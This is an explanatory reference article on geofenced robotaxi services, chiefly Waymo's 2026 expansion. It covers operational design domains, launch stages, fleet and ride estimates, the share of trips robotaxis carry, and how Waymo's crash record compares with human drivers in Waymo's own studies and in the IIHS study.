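# Robotaxis in limited areas: do they amount to a transport revolution, and can they spread?

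## Operational design domains and the stages from pilot to open service

A robotaxi is a car that people hail through an app and ride in with no human driver on board. They take paying passengers in a growning number of cities, always inside a mapped area and under stated conditions. The leading American operator, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By 1 September 2026 it was giving driverless rides in 14 cities, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

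People who follow the industry disagree about the significance of robotaxis in limited areas. Some hold that these services have already transformed transport where they run, others see a gradual and local change, and a third group thinks they matter mainly as a stage on the way to a car that can drive anywhere. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as what a car earns or where the law permits one, and partly a result of imprecise language. For example, "Waymo is in Denver" was true in September 2025, when human drivers were mapping the streets, and still true a year later, when the first passengers got in.

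### The operational design domain

A driving system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of operating conditions in which it is "specifically designed to function". This is the usual definition, from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for driving automation. An ODD can include limits of place, weather and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent, such as lane markings or a median strip. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph.

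ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard for describing ODDs, sorts the conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs, surfaces), environment (weather, light, airborne particles, data connection) and moving things (other traffic and the vehicle itself). A system has one ODD, however many conditions it includes, and works as designed only when all of them are met. For example, a car that can handle freeways and darkness but not ice is outside its ODD on an icy freeway at night.

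Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, sets out in unusually plain terms the ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025.

| Dimension | Waymo's ODD in California |
| --- | --- |
| Roads | All types, including freeways, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | Rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
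| Hours | Day and night |
| Place | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |

Only two real restrictions remain in that table, snow and the edge of the map, or geofence. The geofence is the stranger of the two, since a street just outside it may look exactly like a street just inside. In the same filing, Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable to new environments" and adds that it completes a validation process before driving without a human in any new area. So the geofence shows where the company has finished checking and has permission to drive, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would perform one street further on.

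ISO distinguishes the ODD, the conditions a system is designed to handle, from the "target operational domain", the conditions the cars will actually meet in a particular place. In a city with snowy winters, the target domain includes conditions outside an ODD like the Californian one, so an operator there needs a plan for snowy days.

### Levels 2, 4 and 5

J3016 also sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to who does which part of the driving. At Level 2, or supervised driving, the software steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and intervenes when necessary. At Level 4 the software does all the driving inside its ODD. If a component breaks or the car is about to leave its ODD, the system brings the car to a stable stop without anyone taking over.

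Robotaxis operate at Level 4, but people in an operations centre may still assist them remotely. Under SAE International's definition of remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. For instance, if unannounced roadworks block the way, the assistant can send a new path, and the software then drives the car along it.

A Level 5 system would do everything that a Level 4 system does, but without an ODD. It could drive anywhere in its region of the world where a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. Conditions that stop human drivers, such as floods and white-out snow, would stop it too.

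SAE International warns against reading the level numbers as a ranking of difficulty. Airport people movers have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks behind barriers. A Level 2 system may work on far more roads than any robotaxi, but it stays at Level 2 because someone has to watch it. Testers cannot measure a level, because the manufacturer assigns it based on what the system is designed to do. A Level 4 car therefore remains Level 4 during trials with a safety driver.

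SAE International also objects to calling a geofenced city service "full automation", and its reason bears directly on the dispute over limited services. For somebody who cannot drive, only a Level 5 car would meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for somebody who can. (Waymo's announcements say "fully autonomous", by which the company means that nobody sits behind the wheel.)

### Four boundaries that look alike on a map

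The boundary on a company's or newspaper's map of a robotaxi service could mark where the system can drive, where the regulator allows it to operate, where the company offers rides, or where the company has enough cars to meet demand. These areas often differ greatly.

Capability is the hardest of them to judge from outside. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, advises that third parties cannot establish a vehicle's complete ODD by testing it, so manufacturers must describe it. According to a footnote in SAE International's J3016, an ODD may reflect revenue potential and risk management as well as engineering. SAE even allows a Level 5 car to have a geofence, if the fence follows a national border for legal or business reasons and the car is capable of driving beyond it.

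In California the DMV approves the ODD, and the Public Utilities Commission separately authorises the carrying of passengers. In November 2025 the DMV approved a larger territory for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento. At the end of January 2026 Waymo was still asking the Commission to accept its passenger safety plan for that territory. It carried its first public riders in San Diego on 1 September, more than nine months after the DMV's approval.

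The service a company offers can be narrower than either. In its filing, Waymo reserves the right to change the area, hours or conditions of service for some or all of its cars at any time. It opened its Dallas service to everyone on 4 August 2026 without freeway trips, and announced the same day that driverless testing on the city's freeways would begin "soon". By then, its Californian ODD had included freeways for over a year. In Las Vegas, the service area was 24 square miles in October 2026.

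The number of cars also limits access. Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026) reported an opening territory of 60 square miles, dozens of vehicles, and tens of thousands of people on the waiting list. That is roughly one car per square mile and hundreds of people waiting for each car. Waymo admitted people on a rolling basis and did not say when everyone would be able to ride. For most people on the list that September, the shortage of cars was the obstacle rather than software or law.

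The distinction matters because each boundary is extended in a different way. Engineering and validation extend what the software can do, a permit extends what the operator is allowed to do, a management decision extends the service on offer, and only more vehicles, with somewhere to charge and clean them, extend supply. Denver's 60-square-mile service area therefore does not show that the software would fail outside it, and an ODD of "all roadway types" does not mean that a resident can get a ride to work.

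### From mapping to open service

A launch usually passes through five stages: mapping, supervised testing, driverless testing, invited riders and open service. Waymo's launch in Denver has gone through most of them. According to Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025), the cars arrived in September 2025 with human drivers at the wheel for an "exploratory phase" of mapping streets and talking to local officials. Testing followed, and on 8 July 2026 Waymo said it would soon remove the human specialist there and in three other cities, with employees as the only passengers at first. Invited members of the public began riding on 1 September, so the employees-only stage lasted less than eight weeks, after about ten months of preparation.

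During the testing stages, as Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) outlines, the company compares the system's local driving with a proven baseline, identifies local characteristics, refines the software where needed, and validates the result on the road and in simulation.

California law requires a similar order. A manufacturer must test with a driver on board, then test without one, and only then apply for commercial deployment. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* puts the minimum for light vehicles at 50,000 test miles in each phase, which matches the total of 100,000 in Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). That is a short distance for a large operator. Waymo's cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026, so the whole fleet would drive 100,000 in about four hours. Covington, a law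 firm, is more concerned about the requirements that follow. Seven kinds of change, even to the days of operation, require a modified permit, with further mileage and safety documents each time.

The invited stage can include many riders. Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people from its interest list in Dallas, and more than 100,000 in Houston, before either city had open service, which anyone in the area can use without an invitation. The dates in Waymo's announcements show that the length of this stage also varies.

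| City | First invited riders (2026) | Open service (2026) | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nashville | April | 25 June | Two to three months |
| Dallas | February | 4 August | Five to six months |
| Houston | February | 20 August | About six months |
| San Antonio | February | 14 October | About eight months |
| San Diego and Tampa | 1 September | 14 October | Six weeks |

In February, Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) set a target of opening Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to everyone "later this year", and by mid-October the company had opened at least the first three. San Diego and Tampa reached open service much faster, but Denver, which started on the same day, was not among the cities that Waymo opened on 14 October. The faster launches could reflect Waymo getting better at launching or having more cars by the autumn, and the dates alone are not enough to distinguish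 between these explanations.

Counts of cities often combine these stages. In a post on 8 July, Waymo said that anyone could download its app and hail a car in its network of "over 10 cities", but Dallas, Houston and San Antonio were still open only to invited riders. Waymo reached 14 cities on 1 September by adding three, so it had at most 11 in July, of which at most eight were open to anyone.

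### How much of a city's travel an area can serve

Even open service across a large area covers less travel than one might expect from a map, because a robotaxi can serve only trips that both start and end inside the area. Suppose the area contains half of a city's trip ends, the places where trips start or finish. If the two ends of each trip were independent, a quarter of trips (½ × ½) would have both ends inside the area, half would have one end inside, and a quarter would have neither.

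People shop, eat and see friends fairly near where they live or work, so a trip that starts inside the area is more likely than the average trip to end there. If *p* is the share of trip ends inside the area and *q* is the chance that a trip starting inside also ends inside, the share of trips served is *p* × *q*. When a trip's start and end are independent, *q* equals *p*. If clustering raises *q* to 0.7, an area with half the trip ends can serve 35% of trips. It could serve at most 50%, if no trip crossed the area's boundary.

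A ban on freeways pulls the figure down again. Two neighbourhoods may both lie inside the area and be fifteen minutes apart by freeway but forty by surface streets, and few people will pay to sit through the forty. If one in five of the trips inside the area is like that, 35% falls to 28%. (The 0.7 and the one in five are made-up numbers, there to show the direction and rough size of each effect.)

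The multiplication also means that an operator gains trips faster than it gains territory. If the two ends of a trip are independent, expanding coverage from 50% to 70% of trip ends nearly doubles the share of trips it can serve, from 25% to 49%. Limited coverage is a much bigger problem for someone thinking of selling their car, because all the places they visit in a day need to be inside the boundary. If half of all places are covered and there is no clustering, the chance that home, work and a supermarket are all inside is one in eight.

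### Four tests of a transport revolution

These shares are upper limits because they count all the trips that robotaxis could serve, and people may still find them too expensive or too slow to arrive. Judging whether robotaxis amount to a "transport revolution" therefore requires more than a map of where they can operate, and the later sections apply four tests.

Four measures help show whether robotaxis amount to a transport revolution. The first is how many people can use the service, which depends on the launch stage and the number of cars as well as the area. The second is the share of all trips that robotaxis carry, which can be tiny even in a city where everybody has access. The third is price, compared with what the rider would otherwise have paid for a taxi with a driver, a bus or their own car. The fourth is whether people change their travel habits by giving up cars, leaving public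 transport or making journeys they would not have made before. If a rider takes a robotaxi instead of a human-driven taxi for the same trip at the same fare, little about the city's transport changes except who does the driving.

The four tests are this reference's own, and writers on the subject weigh them differently. When Waymo opened its service in Nashville, it quoted James Brown, president of the National Federation of the Blind of Tennessee. Access alone matters a great deal to him, because every earlier ride had depended on another person. A transport planner in the same city might wait until robotaxis took a larger share of trips before calling them a revolution.

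## Where driverless taxis run at the end of 2026

In October 2026 Waymo served 15 American cities with roughly 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, and it was probably giving between 530,000 and 630,000 rides a week. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has reported more than 250,000. Waymo's rides still come to only about 1% of American ride-hailing trips, and about one in 6,000 of all the trips Americans make. (The arithmetic for these estimates is below.)

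The figures vary widely in reliability. The most reliable cover California, where the Public Utilities Commission publishes operators' ride and mileage data. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the release for July to September. Elsewhere, most figures come from announcements that companies time as they choose, or from press reports of internal plans. Outside trackers fill some gaps. Robotaxi Tracker's *Live Fleet Data and Wait Times*, for example, relies on sightings and waiting times that the public sends in.

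Some services that companies market as robotaxis have a safety monitor on board. *Robotaxi Market State 2026*, a survey by the software vendor SoftwareSeni, lists Avride cars that carried Uber passengers in Dallas with safety monitors present. The table below leaves Avride out because this is supervised driving. Service areas also change quickly. In the last week of October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles in five cities, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

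| Operator | Where | Area | Cars | Rides per week | Who may ride | Anyone on board? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 15 US cities | About 1,860 sq mi (sum of company figures, late October) | About 4,000 (press report, October) | 500,000 (company, March); 530,000 to 630,000 (estimate, September) | Anyone in most cities; invited riders in Denver and Las Vegas | No |
| Zoox | Las Vegas and San Francisco | Parts of both cities | – | – | Visitors to the Las Vegas Strip; early users in San Francisco (late 2025) | No |
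| Apollo Go | China | – | – | Over 250,000 (company; possibly a year old) | – | No, for 58% of the distance driven to date |
| Pony.ai | Shenzhen and other Chinese cities | – | – | About 175 per car in Shenzhen (company, February) | – | No |
| Tesla | Texas, including Austin and Houston | About 250 sq mi in Houston (Lambert, 27 October) | – | – | – | In some cars; Tesla began removing monitors from part of its Austin fleet in January (SoftwareSeni) |

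A dash means that no figure is given.

### Waymo's 15 cities

Waymo does not routinely publish the size of its fleet in each city. Bloomberg compiled a breakdown on 1 September, and *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced it with Waymo as the stated source. Most of the numbers are minimums. The last column combines Waymo's announcements up to the end of October, and the Las Vegas row dates from 21 October.

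| City | Cars | Square miles | Who may ride |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 330 | Anyone |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 | Anyone |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 | Anyone |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 | Uber customers |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 | Uber customers |
| Miami | Over 200 | 100 | Probably anyone |
| Nashville | Over 100 | 60 | Anyone |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | Anyone |
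| Orlando | Over 50 | 60 | Probably anyone |
| Houston | Over 50 | 50 | Anyone |
| San Antonio | Dozens | Over 60 | Anyone |
| San Diego | Dozens | 50 | Anyone |
| Tampa | Dozens | 50 | Anyone |
| Denver | Dozens | 60 | Invited riders |
| Las Vegas | – | 24 | Invited riders |

Most of the fleet is in three areas. The Bay Area and Los Angeles together had about 2,100 of the roughly 3,800 cars in September, and Phoenix had another 500, which left about 1,200 for the other 11 cities. The number of cars per square mile varied even more, with about 7.5 in Los Angeles, 1.4 in Phoenix and 1 in Houston.

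City counts also vary. Herger's post mentions 13 metropolitan areas, 14 cities and 15 cities, partly because San José can count as a city or as part of the Bay Area. By October the usual total was 15, with Las Vegas added.

The areas in the September table add up to about 1,590 square miles. Waymo announced the 250-square-mile expansion on 27 October, covering Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, but did not give a figure for each. The Los Angeles service now runs down the coast to Torrance, and San Diego's reaches north to La Jolla. Coverage of eastern Orlando nearly doubled. Bay Area riders can now get to Berryessa station to change to the regional BART trains. With these additions and Las Vegas, the total is about 1,860 square miles, assuming nothing else changed.

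Waymo appears to have cut the share of its service area limited to invited riders by more than half this autumn. On 1 September, at least four cities were still limited to invited riders (San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa), and they covered 220 of Waymo's 1,590 square miles, or 14%. At the end of October, the cities known to be limited were Denver and Las Vegas, which covered 84 of 1,860 square miles, or less than 5%. Miami and Orlando may also have been limited, because Waymo's post of 8 July did not separate open cities from invited ones. If both still required an invitation, the October share would be about 13%.

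In Austin and Atlanta, riders hail Waymo's cars through Uber. Anyone can ask for one, but Uber may well send a human driver instead. Axios (2025) reported in November 2025 that Uber customers there could state a preference for a robotaxi, but that those who did would wait longer because there were so few cars.

Axios counted five cities with driverless Waymos in that same report, so the number has tripled in under a year. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that when Waymo raised $16 billion in February, it said the money would help it expand into over 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. It was then operating in six metropolitan areas and had added only nine by the end of October. Waymo lists 15 more American cities as "up next" without giving dates.

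### Half a million rides a week, and the target of a million

In March 2026 Waymo said it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week. That was double its figure for April 2025, according to Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, and ten times its figure for May 2024, according to Oh, a journalist at Sherwood News. One of Waymo's chief executives told Bloomberg that the company was aiming for a million a week by the end of 2026.

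Newer national counts are hard to find. When Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, reported its results in July, Pichai (2026) talked about Waymo's new vehicle in *Q2 2026 earnings call* but gave no ride total. In October, Stumpf wrote of "upwards of a half-million" paid rides a week, which could be the March figure repeated.

California's data make a rough estimate possible. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, as Hubbard reports. That was a record for the state, though only about 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April. There are two ways to get from there to a national figure:

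- **From the March total.** California's rides peaked at about 330,000 a week in the spring, so at least 170,000 of the 500,000 rides in March were in other states. If rides there have not fallen since, September's total was at least 357,000 + 170,000, or about 530,000.
- **From the number of cars.** Waymo had about 2,150 cars in California in September, counting around 50 in San Diego, so each gave about 166 rides a week, or 24 a day. If the other 1,650 cars were just as busy, they gave another 274,000 rides, for a total of about 630,000.

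The higher estimate is probably too high, because many of the cars outside California were in cities where the service had only just opened to riders. The lower one includes no growth outside California since March, although Waymo has launched in several more cities since then. The true figure for September is probably between the two.

Waymo would need 60% to 90% more rides than in September to reach a million by 31 December. At 166 rides per car, that means about 6,000 cars. Semafor, a news site that Stumpf cites, reported that the company wants 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. But the fleet grew only from just over 3,000 in December 2025 to about 4,000 in October 2026, and it would have to double in the last ten weeks of the year to reach 8,000. Waymo could still reach a million rides if new cars are delivered very quickly, but it will more likely miss that target.

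### Zoox, the Chinese operators and Europe

Zoox, which Amazon owns, uses a purpose-built vehicle with no steering wheel. In late 2025 S&P Global (2025) described its fleet as active in eight cities, but most of that activity was testing. Zoox offered public rides only along the Las Vegas Strip and, for early users, in parts of San Francisco, and both services were free. In March 2026 it announced that it would expand both areas.

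It is unclear when Zoox began to charge for rides, because neither available source is strong. According to SoftwareSeni, rides were still free around the middle of 2026 while Zoox waited for regulators to approve a paid service. INDmoney, an investment site, wrote after Waymo's September launches that Zoox had "crossed from demonstration to paid service". Even if INDmoney is right, Zoox's paid service covers only parts of two cities and is much smaller than Waymo's.

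China is the only other country with a service of comparable size, but its figures need more care. *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会"毕业"* (AutocarMax, 2026), a Chinese motoring column, gives three figures for Apollo Go: over 250,000 rides in the week to 21 October 2026, about 17 million rides in total, and 240 million kilometres driven, 140 million of them with nobody at the wheel. All three match figures Baidu published in autumn 2025. They cannot all be right for both years, because a service giving 250,000 rides a week would add 13 million to its total in twelve months. Most likely, the column put a new date on old numbers. In that case, 250,000 describes Apollo Go in autumn 2025, when Waymo's weekly count was also between 250,000 and 400,000, and the current figure could be quite different.

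Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, announced in February that its cars in Shenzhen were averaging 25 orders a day each, a record for the city. Waymo's cars in California averaged 24 a day in September, so at their best the two companies keep a car about equally busy. A record in one city is little evidence of how many cars Pony.ai can keep that busy. The carmaker Xpeng received approval on 26 October for driverless demonstration services across all of Guangzhou. The approval covers a very large area but is not evidence that Xpeng is providing rides there. WeRide, also Chinese, removed the human operators from some of its commercial cars in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, in partnership with Uber.

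None of Waymo's counted rides so far have been in Europe. The company is testing in London and Tokyo, and says it is "laying the groundwork" for a service in the Madrid region. It uses the same phrase about Toronto, where it hopes to carry its first riders in 2028, so the phrase can refer to a service at least a year away.

### How much of each city is inside the service area

The table divides Waymo's service areas on 1 September by the land in the Census Bureau's 2020 urban areas, which include only built-up land. This is a fairer comparison for a taxi service than official US metropolitan areas, which consist of whole counties. Greater Phoenix, for example, covers about 14,600 square miles, most of it desert, and Waymo serves 350 square miles, or 2.4% of that.

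| Urban area | Waymo's area (sq mi) | Built-up land (sq mi) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco–Oakland and San José | 330 | 800 | 41% |
| Phoenix | 350 | 1,110 | 32% |
| Miami | 100 | 1,244 | 8% |
| Los Angeles | 120 | 1,637 | 7% |
| San Diego | 50 | 675 | 7% |
| Atlanta | 100 | 2,553 | 4% |
| Houston | 50 | 1,753 | 3% |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 50 | 1,747 | 3% |

Two regions stand apart from the rest, even after the October expansion raised the share of built-up land that Waymo covers in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and San Diego. If all 250 new square miles had gone to Los Angeles, Waymo would still cover less than a quarter of the built-up land there.

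The share of people inside a service area is usually higher than the share of land, because operators start in dense districts. In the Bay Area, about 5.35 million people live on 800 built-up square miles. The city of San Francisco, which is entirely inside Waymo's area, has 874,000 people on 47 square miles. Waymo covers another 283 square miles, which would contain about 1.7 million people if they are as dense as the region outside the city, which averages about 5,950 people per square mile. Waymo's area would then hold roughly 2.6 million people, or 48% of the population on 41% of the land.

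The share of destinations may be higher still. Waymo says it designs its areas around "the places you actually need to go" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14*, 2026). Offices, stadiums and airports attract many trips but have few residents, so a count of residents misses them.

California's regulatory filings contain a much larger map, which is easy to mistake for the service area. Waymo's latest filing lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. Hubbard points out that this is the area Waymo has reported on since the state approved its expansion in August. The published version omits the number of trips in each tract, so outsiders can't tell how many of the new tracts have had any rides.

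### What share of trips robotaxis carry

Waymo provides about 1% of American ride-hailing trips. Lyft reported about 828 million rides for 2024, or 16 million a week. If Lyft has 25% to 30% of the American market, the whole market is between 53 and 64 million rides a week. The midpoint of the two estimates for Waymo, 580,000 rides a week, is 0.9% to 1.1% of the total. Ride-hailing has grown since 2024, so the true share may be slightly lower.

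In California the share is several times higher. The state has about 12% of the American population, and its residents may use ride-hailing more than average. If California accounts for 12% to 20% of the national market, it has roughly 7 to 12 million ride-hailing trips a week, and Waymo's 357,000 are 3% to 5% of them. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* similarly called robotaxis "only a fraction of taxi trips in the state", based on data up to September 2025. Robotaxi rides have risen by half since then.

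In China, robotaxis made up less than 1% of the shared-ride fleet in 2025, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate quoted by AutocarMax. That is a share of vehicles rather than trips, but the order of magnitude is the same as in the United States.

Waymo's rides are a tiny share of all US travel. The 2022 federal household travel survey found that Americans each make about 2.3 trips a day by any means, including walking. For 340 million people, that is about 5.5 billion trips a week. Assuming 1.5 passengers per ride, Waymo's 580,000 weekly rides are 870,000 personal trips, or 0.016% of the total. The share would be even smaller using the previous survey, from 2017, which found over three trips a day.

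The service runs in only 15 cities, so a national average understates its share of trips where it operates. Waymo's largest fleet, of 1,200 cars, is in the Bay Area. If those cars are as busy as cars in the rest of California, they give about 200,000 rides a week, or 300,000 trips if each passenger is counted separately. The region's 5.35 million residents make about 86 million trips a week, so Waymo carries about 0.35% of them.

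The size of the service area cannot explain such a low share. If the area contains 48% of trip ends, the formula in the previous section implies that it could serve 23% of the region's trips, even if people had no tendency to travel close to home. Waymo carries about one in 65 of those trips. Carrying all of them would take about 80,000 cars at the current number of rides per car, and Waymo had 1,200 there in September. People would also have to prefer a robotaxi to the car they already own.

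## The case that limited services are already a transformation

The case that robotaxis have already changed transport rests on the claim that the hard part is over. Carrying paying strangers around a city with nobody at the wheel used to be a research problem, and on this view the remaining work is opening more cities. The case can't rest on volume, because robotaxis make up such a small share of trips even in the Bay Area.

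Waymo's executives talk in roughly these terms. When the company opened to its first riders in four more cities in February 2026, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana spoke of laying "groundwork for service in 20+ cities". In the same announcement, Waymo credited its "generalizable technology" and promised to keep following its "market entry playbook".

Investors made the same bet that month, putting in $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. At an assumed $20 a ride, the 500,000 weekly rides of March 2026 bring in about half a billion dollars a year, so the valuation was more than 200 times annual fares. That price makes sense only if the business grows much larger. It is also partly the owner's own opinion, because the money came from "parent Alphabet and others", according to Axios.

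The firmest statement among independent writers is in The Argument's January 2026 article *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, which calls the cars "staggeringly safer". But the article covers only safety, and its writer notes in a footnote that there is "a lot more uncertainty" about how robotaxis will affect traffic and public transport.

### Removing the driver and repeating the launch

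Every extra taxi with a human driver needs another person for each shift, and so does a robotaxi with a safety driver. Once the software drives alone, an operator can add supply by buying cars. A new city still needs maps, validation, a permit and somewhere to charge, but on this view expansion requires no new inventions.

If the argument is right, the cars should drive about as well in later cities as in the first ones, and on Waymo's figures to June 2026, they do. In Austin and Atlanta, where its service is relatively new, the company had 0.52 and 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix, 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. These rates are better evidence than the number of launches that the software works in new cities. But they cover only American cities without much snow, so they provide little evidence of how the cars would drive in Denver in January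 or in London.

Robotaxis are also popular with riders in newer cities. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in August 2025 that the average Waymo in Atlanta and Austin was "busier than 99% of our drivers" in completed trips per day, Axios reported. The comparison somewhat favors the robotaxis, since many Uber drivers work only a few hours a day.

Robotaxis still need some human labour, but far less than one person per car. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped cars 161,824 times between July and September 2026, according to Hubbard, or roughly once a day per car. The rate was 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter, so the work grows with the distance driven.

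### Waymo's crash record over 271 million miles

The argument that robotaxi services can be replicated in more places depends on the cars being safe enough. Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. It compares them with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and counting every crash regardless of fault. It adjusts the human figures by giving more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most, and by adding injury crashes that drivers never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total.

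| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals are this report's own calculation, using exact Poisson limits on Waymo's counts and treating the human rate as known. They account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

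The reduction in injury crashes is largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 with other vehicles against an expected 404. It is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88 against an expected 169. These collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The results have held up as the fleet has grown. In Waymo's previous edition, which covered 170.7 million miles to December 2025, injury crashes were also reduced by 82%. Both editions recorded three serious crashes, although human drivers would have had about 20 more over the added distance. Some of that improvement may be due to delayed paperwork, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Deaths are still too rare for Waymo to compare separately.

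Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research behind the method, as Gizmodo pointed out. Waymo replied that the papers are peer-reviewed and that researchers can get the raw data. One of these papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to 56.7 million miles.

### What outside researchers found

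The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts from a mismatch in the data, because robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, involving several companies, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

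That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The human average includes a different mix of cities from Waymo's mileage, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there gives nearly the same reduction, about 67%.

Some of the detailed results are based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on two collisions. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an uncertainty interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

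*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. The comparison can't show who crashes more often, but it can include companies that keep their mileage secret. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars across all companies struck another vehicle 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

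A car that brakes abruptly could produce the same ratio because other drivers would hit it more often. Teoh and colleagues' results count against that explanation, since other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven cars. The interval for that figure just includes no difference, so a small braking effect remains possible.

The outside studies are not fully independent of Waymo, which writes the crash descriptions and supplies the mileage. The mileage, at least, can be roughly checked against Waymo's filings with the state regulator. Waymo's mileage figures imply about 29 million miles a quarter in California in the first half of 2026, and the filings imply about 28 million for the second quarter.

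### The dispute over the human benchmark

Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) is the best-known case against treating robotaxi safety as settled. The Argument replied that he had lumped Waymo together with weaker companies, much like judging airlines by the crashes of home-built planes. That is a fair defense of Waymo, but it also limits what Waymo's record can prove about robotaxis in general. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to Waymo's future cities.

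Waymo and IIHS both exclude freeways from the human figures, which mostly answers another complaint, that Waymo's roads were easy. Gizmodo noted that until November 2025 Waymo drove almost entirely on city streets, whereas about a quarter of human driving is on highways and freeways. A narrower version of the complaint is stronger, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and nobody has the mileage data to adjust for that difference.

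The choice of human benchmark matters more than one might expect. The table gives injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's comparison runs to June 2026, and the IIHS comparison covers 2021 to 2024.

| City | Waymo's cars, by its own count | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars, IIHS count | Human drivers, IIHS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
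| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is more than five times the IIHS one. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure from 1.27 to only about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Waymo compares its cars with traffic on the dense streets where they mainly drive, while IIHS uses the whole urban area. Waymo's approach compares driving in more similar conditions, but it also makes the headline percentage depend heavily on a statistical adjustment.

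A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's own, higher crash counts with the lower IIHS rates for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate is still 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin. The finding that Waymo crashes less than human drivers therefore looks secure, but the "80% to 90% safer" figure depends on the benchmark.

Waymo's injury figures look better partly because some of its cars are empty when they crash, so they have no occupants to injure. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes above a severity threshold injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and its reduction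 in airbag crashes is also 82%. I find no good answer to this in the critics' arguments, although airbag deployments measure how often serious crashes happen rather than how many people they hurt.

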